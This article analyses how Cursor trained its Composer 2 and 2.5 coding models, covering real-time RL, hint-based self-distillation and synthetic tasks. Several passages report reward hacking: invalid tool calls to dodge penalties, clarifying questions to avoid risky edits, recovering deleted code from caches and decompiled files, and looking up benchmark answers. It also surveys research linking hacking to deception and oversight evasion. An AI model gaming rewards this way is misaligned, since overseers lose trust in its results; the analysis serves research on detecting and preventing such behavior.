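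The result shows that Composer 2 didn't lose variety as it gained reliability, at least on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model learned new solutions, because best-of-K also rises when rare successes become common. For example, a model that solves a problem once in every 100 attempts has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 20% without teaching it a new solution, that chance rises to 83%.

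A better test would give the pre-RL model a very large number of attempts, to see whether it ever solved the problems that Composer 2 could solve. The technical report is more careful than Rush, saying that RL improved the model's "effective coverage" of correct solutions under repeated sampling, and the evidence supports that claim. Cursor has published no best-of-K results for Composer 2.5.

### Learning from real users

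Simulated environments can reproduce a developer's computer fairly well, but they are worse at reproducing the developer's behavior. Cursor has therefore also trained Composer on real sessions, an approach it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version on CursorBench and other evaluations, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in one day.

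Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version of the model that Cursor is about to update. This matters because users' reactions are a noisy signal. Developers currently react to most edits within an hour. Cursor expects to hear from users less often as agents take on longer jobs, and Cassano said the cycle would then have to become longer again.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward. Cassano described it as looking for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's work, and Jackson and colleagues say that part of it depends on the edits the model makes. They tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users:

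| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes in user behavior were favorable, but they were small, and Cursor gave no margins of error. An edit that stays in the codebase is also only a rough sign of quality, because a developer may keep mediocre code that is not worth fixing.

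Composer learned ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The model also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because bad edits lowered its reward and it could avoid that penalty by not writing code. This was harder to recognize as a fault, since questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

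Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulation, because users complain when they don't get what they asked for. That is plausible for an agent that stops editing files, but less so for faults users don't notice, such as a subtle bug that appears months later.

Real-time RL can't replace simulated RL, and Dzhulgakov called it the "cherry on top". Each user request produces only one rollout, so there is no group of attempts to compare it with. Cassano said the method also leaves GPUs idle for long periods, because Cursor waits for data from the current version of the model before updating it. A poor rollout in production annoys a customer, while one in simulation wastes only some computing time. The model must also be good already, or people won't use it enough to provide feedback.

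Cursor has not said whether it applied real-time RL to Composer 2.5, and the launch post doesn't mention it. Jackson and colleagues give results only for Composer 1.5, and Cassano's comments come from an interview about Composer 2. Cursor's product page describes the method in the present tense but doesn't specify a version of Composer.

AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, describes a slower way to use feedback after Composer 2.5's release, which would not require updating the model every few hours. Users rate responses and leave comments, and Cursor tests which version of a model people prefer. It then uses the results to design evaluations and harder training tasks for later models.

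## Textual feedback at the point of a mistake

The credit-assignment problem made it hard for Cursor to correct specific habits in Composer 2.5, such as bad tool calls, confusing explanations and coding style violations. A single reward for a long session can show that something went wrong, but it gives little information about where.

Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls an unavailable tool. The harness returns the error "Tool not found", and the agent carries on with valid calls. One mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward.

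If the session ends well, ordinary RL even reinforces the slip along with everything else the agent did.

### From a hint to a training signal

Cursor addressed this in Composer 2.5 with targeted textual feedback. Cursor picks a target message, a turn in the rollout where the model could have done better, and inserts a short hint into the context at that point describing the improvement. In the missing-tool example, the hint begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and lists the tools.

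The same model then processes the turn with the hint in its context, which makes the missing tool less likely and a valid replacement more likely. Cursor uses these new next-token probabilities as the teacher. The student is the model with the original context, which has no hint. An extra loss, based on KL divergence, moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's for that turn only, while ordinary RL continues over the whole rollout. Cursor wants the model to learn to act as if it had read the hint even when there is none.

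Cursor calls this on-policy distillation, which normally means that the teacher assigns probabilities to the tokens the student has already written, so nobody has to generate a new session. In Cursor's own example, the model gets the error and continues past it, whereas TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a rollout that pauses for the hint and resumes after the correction. The teacher supplies a set of probabilities, not an answer to copy, although *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Cursor as using the correct output to teach the model.

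Cursor describes the loss only in words. Written out, it would look like this:

L = L_RL + λ Σₜ D(Sₜ, Tₜ)

Sₜ = π(· | c, y₍<t₎)

Tₜ = π(· | c, h, y₍<t₎)

L_RL is the ordinary RL loss, and the sum covers the tokens of the target turn. π is the model, c the original context, h the hint, and y₍<t₎ the part of the turn before token t. S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token. D is the KL divergence between them, and λ sets its weight relative to the reward.

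Training should adjust S and hold T fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the hint. Cursor doesn't mention this detail, but *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a closely related method.

### The missing tool in numbers

Suppose the model is about to write the name of a tool, each name is a single token, and there are only three candidates. These probabilities are invented:

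| Tool | Student (no hint) | Teacher (with hint) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Right tool | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Another valid tool | 0.10 | 0.15 |

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the two results are:

KL(student‖teacher) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) ≈ 1.49 − 0.29 − 0.04 = 1.16

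KL(teacher‖student) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.60) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ −0.12 + 0.78 + 0.06 = 0.72

With the student first, the terms are weighted by the student's own probabilities, so the largest penalty is for favoring something the teacher rejects, such as the missing tool. With the teacher first, the student is penalized most for neglecting something the teacher favors, in this case the right tool. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses the standard names, reverse KL for student-first and forward KL for teacher-first. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking" because the student can settle on one of the teacher's preferred options, while forward KL is "mass-covering" because the student has to give some probability to all of them.

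In this example both versions would teach nearly the same lesson. They differ more when the student almost never considers the right tool. The last two columns below show how strongly the first training step would push each tool's score, the number that the model converts into a probability:

| Tool | Student | Teacher | Push, student-first | Push, teacher-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 0.900 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.85 |
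| Right tool | 0.001 | 0.80 | +0.01 | +0.80 |
| Another valid tool | 0.099 | 0.15 | +0.29 | +0.05 |

Student-first KL would initially steer the model to the other valid tool, because the right one has so little probability. Teacher-first KL would promote the right tool immediately. This helps if the hint is good, but a bad hint can introduce behavior the model would hardly ever have tried.

### Where the idea comes from

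Distillation traditionally trains a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher" on a fixed set of texts, so the student gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. To fix this, on-policy distillation has the student write the text and the teacher score each token. But the teacher usually has to be a stronger model, and running one alongside the student takes a lot of compute.

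In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student, but the teacher gets extra information. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this relies on a model sometimes being able to judge an attempt better than it can produce one unaided. *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* (2026), in which an outside project compares its own plans with the launch post, lists three papers that Cursor cites as background. All three date from January 2026 and differ mainly in what information the teacher gets.

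In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher copy of the model the reference solution to each mathematics problem. They trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared the method with GRPO, a group-based RL method. The smallest model's average on three competition tests rose from 37.1% to 43.4% with self-distillation and to 37.7% with GRPO. The largest model scored about the same with both methods, at 64.8% with self-distillation and 64.0% with GRPO. These scores are from the best checkpoints; after 100 steps of self-distillation, the largest model scored 63.4%. Self-distillation used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

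Zhao and colleagues also found that the teacher and student often disagreed more about stylistic words, such as the connectives in a chain of reasoning, than about the mathematics. Those words dominated the training signal, and performance could collapse. They fixed this by capping how much any single candidate token could contribute to the loss. Cursor could face the same problem, because a hint to Composer about a tool might change the tone of the whole message, and most of the KL loss could then come from the tone.

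Hübotter and colleagues worked on something closer to Cursor's problem. Their teacher got feedback from the environment, such as a runtime error or a failed test. They show that their loss amounts to RL with a separate advantage for each possible token:

advantage = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

In the first example, that gives −2.5 for the missing tool and +1.0 for the right one. On 131 programming-contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% under GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

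The researchers then averaged all the token-level advantages in an attempt into one number, so the feedback no longer targeted specific parts of it. This version did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO. The gain therefore came partly from richer feedback and partly from applying it at the right place. Cursor bases its argument for its method on the second effect.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used an expert's worked example as the extra information. When asked to choose the correct tool call, a model solved 42% of the tasks without an example and all of them with one. The paper's main finding was that self-distillation could teach one skill after another with little loss of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the examples caused severe forgetting. Keeping earlier skills is useful for a method that corrects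 many small habits in one long training run.

But the students also copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher. A teacher shown an example may begin with "Following the example…", and the student sometimes began the same way without having seen one. Excluding the first few tokens from the loss suppressed this, though Shenfeld and colleagues call it a heuristic fix. The equivalent fault in Composer would be thanking the user for a reminder that the user hadn't given.

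Both Hübotter's and Shenfeld's groups found that larger models benefit more, because they are better at using the extra information. Shenfeld's method trailed ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, but led by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. This is encouraging for a model as big as Kimi K2.5, but neither group tested a model near a trillion parameters.

### Hints for agents

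The three papers mostly cover training models on single answers. Two papers published after Composer 2.5's release show what changes when a task has many dependent steps, as a coding session does.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, trained customer-service agents that use tools to look up and change orders. They first gave the teacher a complete successful session for the same task. The success rate fell from 27.2% to 22.5%, below that of the untrained model. The teacher favored the actions from the successful session, even when the student's session had gone differently and those actions no longer made sense.

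They then replaced the full session with a short diagnosis of each turn, which the model itself wrote after reading the finished rollout. The success rate rose to 34.9%. GRPO reached 33.2% with eight times as many rollouts and about twice the GPU time. The teacher given short diagnoses did only slightly better than GRPO but much better than the teacher given the full session, which supports Cursor's choice of a short hint about one turn.

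Liu and colleagues also measured which part of the agent's output the correction affects. In one session, the agent invented a customer's name and called a tool to look it up, and the tool returned only an error saying that no such user was found. A teacher given this error message differed from the student mainly on the customer's name. With the diagnosis, it differed on the choice of tool, because the agent should have asked the customer first. Across all turns with a wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the teacher–student difference with the error message and 37.6% with the diagnosis. Passing "Tool not found" to the teacher might therefore achieve little, because the hint has to identify the decision that was wrong.

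*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Cursor's setting. It trains coding agents with reminders, some of which apply to the whole task and some only to the next turn. The teacher gets a turn-level reminder only while it scores that turn. It scores the failed rollouts, while the model learns to repeat its successful ones.

A 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 36.6% to 47.9% on three versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real software issues. Earlier fine-tuning stages added five points, and the reminder stage added the other 6.3. On 200 other tasks, process errors, such as ignoring a tool's output, fell from 446 to 222.

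These results make it plausible that hints can improve a coding agent, but they don't test Cursor's method on its own. The last stage combined both kinds of reminder with imitation of successful rollouts, and its KL loss covered every turn of a failed rollout. Luo and colleagues also didn't compare that stage with ordinary RL.

In their tests of the teacher, the original model corrected its behavior after only 46% of reminders. Fine-tuning it on examples of following reminders raised this to 77% and improved the finished agent. When the model ignores a hint, the teacher's probabilities barely differ from the student's, so the student has little to learn from them.

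Other researchers also combine hints with a reward for the whole session, as Cursor does. *ComputerSD* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. A separate analyzer scores each step and writes guidance for it, and training combines the resulting token-level signal with a GRPO reward for the whole rollout. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the KL divergence from the reward before comparing the attempts in a group. That would suit Cursor's purpose less well because it combines the penalty for one bad turn with everything else in a single number for the entire session.

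*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a different method, in which the model writes a second attempt after reading a critique and then learns to produce that better answer the first time. For a long coding session, this would mean running the tools again from the corrected step onward, whereas Cursor's method needs only another pass over the existing text.

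### What Cursor has not published

Cursor hasn't disclosed the direction of the KL loss. Its statement that the loss moves the student's probabilities "toward the teacher's" fits either one, and the published experiments disagree:

| Experiment | Student-first KL | Teacher-first KL |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, competition mathematics after 50 steps (36.7% before training) | 37.5% | 43.9% |
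| Luo and colleagues, average of three coding tests | 47.9% | 46.7% |

Hübotter and colleagues wrote their loss with the student first but found training more stable with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric blend of the two directions. Shenfeld and colleagues derived the student-first version from theory but got better results with the other direction. The tasks, models and kinds of extra information all differ, so Cursor's choice can't be safely inferred.

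Moving a student toward a teacher that earns more reward doesn't always raise the student's own reward, either. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves this for both student-first KL and the symmetric blend. For instance, a student might learn the first step of the teacher's plan but not yet the second, and do worse than with its old plan. The paper proposes a teacher-first loss that guarantees improvement under certain local assumptions.

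The weight λ is also unknown, and results from Hübotter and colleagues show that the balance between textual feedback and reward matters. Mixing their method with GRPO helped a model of 0.6 billion parameters, whose judgments as a teacher were unreliable, but slightly hurt one of 8 billion. Cursor can hardly drop the reward, because its hints cover only selected turns and only the reward indicates whether the model completed the task.

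Cursor also doesn't specify which copy of the model acts as teacher. When Hübotter and colleagues used the student's current weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. A copy frozen at the start of training reached 48.8%, and a slowly updated average of recent weights reached 49.3%. Luo and colleagues also got their worst results from a teacher that shared the student's current weights. This may have been less of a problem for Composer 2.5, since the hints applied only to individual turns, alongside the main RL objective.

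The largest gap in Cursor's description is who or what writes the hints and how Cursor finds the messages to correct. Failed tool calls are easy to find because the harness records an error, and a fixed template can supply the list of tools for the hint. *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* proposes this approach for its first version and leaves style and communication for later, because they would need a language model to write the hints. Cursor also used textual feedback for style and communication, so templates alone were probably not enough.

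If a language model wrote the feedback, it matters which one. Liu and colleagues used the model being trained. *MulFeRL* (2026), which tests Hübotter's method as a baseline, used GPT-4o. The teacher's probabilities still come from the student's own model, but some of the knowledge in them comes from GPT-4o, which is stronger.

Cursor also published no ablation comparing Composer 2.5 with an otherwise identical model trained without the hints. It didn't report the number of "Tool not found" errors before and after, which would have been a simple test of its own example. Composer 2.5 was also trained longer and on harder tasks than Composer 2, so its higher scores can't show what the textual feedback contributed.

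### When the hint is wrong

Hints written by a model are often bad. A researcher on Liu's team checked 75 by hand and judged 59% correct, 9% partly correct, 17% wrong and 15% useless. Some of the bad hints attributed an earlier mistake to the latest turn, and others confidently proposed a next step that nothing in the session supported.

The method worked anyway, partly because the hint only influences the teacher. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the agent to imitate the corrected actions in the same hints, it succeeded 29.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for their method. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 nats per token, while KL divergence has no upper limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.60 and a mistaken hint cuts the teacher's probability to 0.0001, that token alone adds 5.2 nats to the student-first KL loss. Capping the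 loss, as Zhao and colleagues did, would limit the effect of such a hint.

A true hint can also teach a bad habit. Suppose an agent spends ten turns looking for a bug, and the hint for its first turn is "the fault is in the date parser". The teacher will go straight to that file. The student doesn't have that information, so it can only learn to guess, or to search less before it starts editing. Liu and colleagues found such hints among their errors and call the problem hindsight leakage. A list of available tools is much safer if the agent's instructions already contain that list, as the word "Reminder" suggests. The student can then learn to make better use of information it has. Luo and colleagues discard reminders that are ambiguous, can't be verified or give away the reference solution. Cursor hasn't described any such filter.

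A different risk is that the model may apply narrow hints too broadly. Cursor limits the loss to one turn, but the update changes parameters that the model uses everywhere. "Use the search tool instead of a shell command" may be good advice in the session that prompted it, but if thousands of updates repeat it, the model may avoid shell commands even where they work better.

The reward for the whole rollout gives some protection against bad habits learned from hints, because RL will discourage habits that make the agent fail its tasks. But it is a weak check on the behavior Cursor was targeting. Cursor introduced the hints because a stray tool call or a confusing message barely changes the final reward, and an equally minor bad habit learned from a hint would barely change it either.

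## Synthetic tasks and the shortcuts the model found

A reward for a whole rollout assigns credit poorly, and the model also stops learning from it once it succeeds nearly every time. Cursor reports that Composer reached this point during RL, when it began to solve most of its training problems.

The model learns only from groups in which the rewards differ. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the model attempts each task 16 times:

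| Success rate on the task | Groups in which all 16 rewards are the same | Average size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.01% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 19% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.02 |

The model learns as little from a task it solves 1% of the time as from one it solves 99% of the time. If Composer 2.5's reward also covered style, as Composer 2's did, correct solutions to the same task could still earn slightly different rewards, but the model would learn from those differences to write tidier code rather than to solve harder problems.

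Cursor responded by selecting harder tasks and creating new ones throughout the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, but did not say how many.

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to keep tasks at the right difficulty. A language model writes a task, and the agent in training attempts it several times. The researchers aimed for a 50% success rate and rewrote or discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard. Five rounds of about 300 tasks each raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 37.2% to 61.5%.

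Their first attempt at the fifth round produced smaller gains. They repeated it with a stronger model writing the tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent solved at most half the time. These harder tasks had shorter descriptions, averaging 117 words, compared with 227 in the fourth round.

### Where the tasks come from

Developers can build tasks from the history of public projects. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that takes a real change to a codebase, asks the model to make the same change, and checks the result with the original change's tests. A change is kept only if the original solution passes those tests and an empty one fails. After this check and filters for popularity and code quality, about 236,000 changes yielded 30,000 to 60,000 tasks.

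Other methods make new problems out of existing code. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) mentions making small automatic changes, having a language model rewrite code, and using models that learn to insert bugs. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) had language models invent whole projects instead. They argue that tasks from existing projects focus too narrowly on fixing reported issues, while invented projects can also cover work such as writing a library from scratch.

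Cursor says it used a range of approaches "grounded in real codebases", but describes only one, feature deletion. It also didn't disclose which model generated the tasks, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out.

### Feature deletion on a small codebase

A Python program for an online shop might have one file that adds up the prices in a customer's cart, another that applies discount codes, and a third that uses both to handle checkout. Six of its 40 tests might check discounts, including one that applies the code SPRING10 to a €50 cart and checks that the total is €45.

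An agent receives the project with instructions to remove a feature that the tests cover. It deletes the discount file, and also the lines in the checkout file that use it, so that checkout doesn't crash. The shop still works but always charges full price. The six discount tests now fail and the other 34 pass.

The model in training then receives the reduced project and a request: "Add percentage discount codes that stop working after their expiry date." It has to work out how checkout calculates a total, write the discount function and connect it to checkout. It earns the reward if all 40 tests pass.

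The original code proves that the task has a solution, and the project's own tests can check the new version. The agent can also make the task harder by removing a larger feature.

### What can go wrong

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of task for another coding model, along with detailed checks. The report came out six months after Composer 2.5. Cursor has not said whether it used similar checks.

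The agent may delete too much or too little code. If it removes part of the cart along with the discounts, some of the other 34 tests will fail. If a working copy of the discount function remains elsewhere in the project, the six discount tests may still pass. Reflection AI catches both problems by running the tests after the deletion and again after restoring the feature. It also requires each task to pass three separate trials, which excludes tasks with inconsistent results.

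Traces of the old code are harder to find. Python saves compiled copies of the files it runs, and these can remain after the agent deletes the discount file. The project's version history may contain all of the original code. Reflection AI removes the relevant history, rebuilds files that derive from the code, and scans for surviving copies. It then has adversarial agents look for leaked material and try to use it to pass the tests.

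Weak tests let a wrong solution pass. If every test used the discount code SPRING10, a function that took 10% off for any code would earn the full reward. Reflection AI has a judge model list the requirements before it sees the tests. The judge then checks that breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to write incomplete solutions that still pass.

An ambiguous description can instead make a good solution fail. For example, "after their expiry date" doesn't make clear which time zone determines when the day ends. If a hidden test uses one time zone, the model may lose the reward for reasonably choosing another. A second Reflection AI judge looks for such cases and, where practical, writes an alternative solution to show that the tests wrongly reject it.

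Kim and colleagues showed how much wording can matter by changing only the description of one task and keeping its code, reference solution and tests the same. The task was to find the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. When the description didn't specify whether points on the boundary counted, the agent never succeeded. A precise description raised its success rate to 50%, and a version that included the name of the faulty method and the error message raised it to 100%.

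Developers who select for low success rates to find harder tasks will therefore also collect vague ones, unless they have another way to tell the two apart. A leaked solution has the opposite effect and makes a hard task look easy. Reflection AI started with several million candidate tasks of all kinds and kept nearly one million.

### The two shortcuts

Cursor describes two "sophisticated workarounds" that Composer 2.5 found during training. One used a leftover cache from a Python type checker, a program that checks whether each function receives the right kind of data. Type checkers may save information about the code to speed up the next check. Composer 2.5 worked out the cache's format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which consists of its name, its inputs and the kind of result it returns.

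In the other case, the model found compiled Java code and decompiled it into something close to readable source. This let it reconstruct the interface of a third-party library, the set of functions the library offers to other programs. Cursor doesn't specify whether this happened in a feature-deletion task.

Neither example is outright cheating, as rewriting the tests would be. A signature doesn't contain the function's code, so the model still had to write it. Decompiling a library to learn how to call it can also be sensible engineering. But a developer who requests a new feature usually has no deleted version of it, so learning to search for one helps a model mainly in training.

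The first shortcut may also point to a fault in the task. If hidden tests call a function by an exact name that the description doesn't give, an honest attempt can succeed only by guessing the name. The tests probably were hidden or didn't call the function directly, since otherwise the model could have read the signature in them. Cursor gives too little detail to tell whether the task had this fault.

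RL can turn a shortcut the model finds by chance into a habit. Suppose one attempt in 16 finds the cache and passes, while the others fail. That attempt gets an advantage of +0.94 and each of the others gets −0.06, so training strongly reinforces everything in the successful attempt, including the search for leftover files. In a separate post on reward hacking, Cursor later reported that Composer 2.5 also looked up known answers during benchmark tests.

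### Detection and correction

Cursor says it found and diagnosed the shortcuts with "agentic monitoring tools". These were presumably language-model agents that inspected the rollouts, but Cursor doesn't explain how they worked. The reward alone could not have revealed the problem, because a model that cheats in simulated RL "simply posts a higher score", as Jackson and colleagues put it.

The finished code might not reveal it either, because a function with the right signature looks ordinary wherever the signature came from. The evidence is in the earlier steps, where the model opened and decoded the cache. During Beam's RL, Reflection AI gave its reward-hacking judge only the final code changes. That judge could catch hard-coded answers, but it would probably have missed Composer's cache trick.

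Cursor didn't report how many rollouts used shortcuts, how many tasks they affected, or how many cases its monitoring may have missed. The two examples show that the monitoring caught some subtle behavior, but not how common that behavior was. Cursor also didn't say whether or how it corrected the rewards. It was more open about real-time RL, where Jackson and colleagues explained how Composer had exploited the reward and how Cursor changed it.

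When Reflection AI detected a hack, it set the attempt's correctness score to zero. It also updated the judge's instructions as new tricks appeared and removed tasks in which hacks had occurred. When the leak is a leftover cache, removing it is a cleaner fix than penalizing its use, because a penalty works only if the monitor detects the trick.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for detected hacks with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, to keep it from learning a general habit of breaking rules. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the best methods performed about as well as training in an environment with no loophole.

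Earlier research found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can backfire by teaching the model to hide its intent, as Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) note in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Reflection AI monitored Beam's reasoning for signs of hacking but did not penalize the model for what it wrote there.

### Does reward hacking spread?

A model that learns to exploit one kind of task might also cheat on others, or become less trustworthy in general. Researchers have tested this by training models on tasks that reward cheating. Their experiments did not involve Composer 2.5, and Cursor's launch post reports no comparable test of its model.

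There is fairly strong evidence that cheating spreads to other coding tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to override the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, they used a different method, writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into their code. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed those tests looked like such exploits.

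Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks with loopholes. They then tested it on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a hack could pass. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems, but only slightly on larger software tasks.

They also trained the model beforehand on a set of principles that included a rule against gaming evaluations. It still learned to hack the coding tasks, but on simple writing tasks it hacked about half as often as the model trained without those principles.

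Results are mixed on whether learning to hack leads to wider misbehavior. In Khursheed's experiments, extreme misalignment stayed near zero, though the models took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated workplace scenarios. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic result with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently learned to hack when their instructions described the available exploits, but only some became more broadly misaligned.

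One of their tests gives the model a chance to fabricate evidence against a colleague. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model did so 27% of the time after learning to hack. A 120-billion-parameter model trained the same way showed little increase in misalignment.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. As the model learned to hack, it became more willing to deceive users and undermine oversight. This change did not appear in runs where the model never learned to hack, so general damage from the training is an unlikely explanation.

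Inoculation prompting largely prevented the wider misbehavior, even though the model still hacked. So the wider misbehavior depended on how the training presented the hacks as well as how often the model used them. Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment, where the hacking rate reached nearly 100%. Training reinforces cheating much less in a coding model that occasionally finds a leftover file while doing mostly legitimate tasks.

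## Effort calibration and communication style

Cursor tried to improve Composer 2.5's effort calibration and communication style. Effort calibration means spending little work on easy requests and more on hard ones. Communication style is how the model explains its work, answers questions and reports results. A model that has learned only to pass tests can still be tiresome to work with. It might search the whole codebase before fixing a typo, or finish a long job without making clear what it changed.

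Cursor says effort calibration and communication style both matter for real-world usefulness. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that benchmarks miss such qualities because they mostly check whether the code works, while developers also care about readability, waiting time, cost and how the agent behaves during a session. Nate Schmidt is a Cursor engineer who works on evaluations and model behavior. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Schmidt's team noticed that models' public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to them. The argument is sensible, but outsiders have no standard test for the improvements Cursor announced.

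### The length penalty in Composer 2

Cursor hasn't explained how it trained effort calibration in Composer 2.5. For Composer 2, it reduced the reward by a penalty that grew with the length of the rollout:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x is a weighted sum of six quantities:

- tokens of reasoning
- tokens in tool calls
- tokens in the tools' output
- tokens in the final message
- the number of tool calls
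- the number of turns

The settings k and q control the shape of the curve. Cursor hasn't published the weights, or the values of k and q it used in training.

The slope of the curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), gives the cost of a little more work. It starts at 1 and falls as x grows, as long as k and q are positive. If q were 0, the curve would be a straight line and every unit of effort would cost the same. A larger q makes the curve flatten sooner. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2(√(1 + x) − 1):

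| Effort so far (x) | Total penalty | Cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 4.63 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 18.10 | 0.10 |

Cursor chose this shape because users feel each extra bit of work more on a task that needs only a few tool calls than in a session with hundreds.

Calibration comes from comparing attempts at the same task, not from any measure of difficulty in the formula. If every attempt at an easy task succeeds, the shortest one earns the highest reward, so the model learns to stop early. On a hard task, a long attempt may succeed where shorter ones fail, and the reward for success can outweigh the penalty for its extra length.

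A straight-line penalty would make this balance hard to strike. Suppose that success earns 1 point and Cursor multiplies the penalty by 0.05. The curve above deducts 0.05 points when the model goes from 2 units of effort to 4 on an easy task. A straight line that deducted the same amount there would deduct 1.26 points for going from 100 units to 150 on a hard task, so the model would score higher by failing after 100 units than by succeeding after 150. The curve deducts only 0.22 points for those extra 50 units, so the model still scores higher if it finishes the task.

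The penalty can also train the model to give up sooner on hard tasks, because if every attempt fails, the shortest one earns the highest reward. The curve weakens this effect for long attempts but doesn't remove it, and Cursor mentions no exception for failed attempts.

Because x includes turns as well as tool calls, the model can lower its penalty by opening five files in one turn rather than five turns. Cursor reports that Composer 2 learned to make several tool calls in parallel.

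### Rewards for style and communication

Cursor also added auxiliary rewards to Composer 2's main reward for solving the task. These covered coding style and communication, and included penalties for poor use of Cursor's tools. For instance, the model lost reward if it created to-do items and left them unfinished. Unfinished items make it hard for a developer to tell whether the job is done.

Cursor watched for new behaviors during training and occasionally added a reward to correct one. At one point the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor doesn't explain why, but the length penalty may have contributed. If it weighted reasoning tokens more heavily than tokens in tool calls, the model could have reduced the penalty by moving its reasoning into the file it was writing.

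The model also sometimes stopped using the search and editing tools that Cursor built for it and used only the terminal. A model can finish many tasks this way because shell commands can read, search and edit files.

Rewards for style are easy to exploit because they usually measure a stand-in for quality. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model splitting code into artificially small functions to improve its score on a complexity metric. Cursor found the same problem in communication when Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits.

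### Cursor's behavior tests

Cursor built five behavioral tests to use alongside CursorBench. The intent test checks how the model handles ambiguous requests, which can be very short. One CursorBench task, for example, consists of an error trace and the word "fix". The instruction-following test covers the system prompt, the user's messages, and the standing rules and reusable instructions that developers can give the agent.

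The eager-editing test uses questions that call for an answer but no code changes. For example, a developer who asks why a function returns an empty list may not want the agent to rewrite it. The interruption test measures how well the model responds when a user stops it or gives feedback partway through a job. The fifth test measures the quality of the code and its comments.

For each test, Cursor picked examples likely to bring out the behavior and wrote a grading rubric. This is a reasonable way to measure qualities that automatic checks can't. The tests also cover opposite faults, which helps because a model that never edited anything would pass the eager-editing test but fail most of CursorBench.

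Cursor published no scores on these tests in its Composer 2 results or in the Composer 2.5 launch post, so the tests show which behaviors Cursor was watching but not how well either model behaved.

### What changed in Composer 2.5

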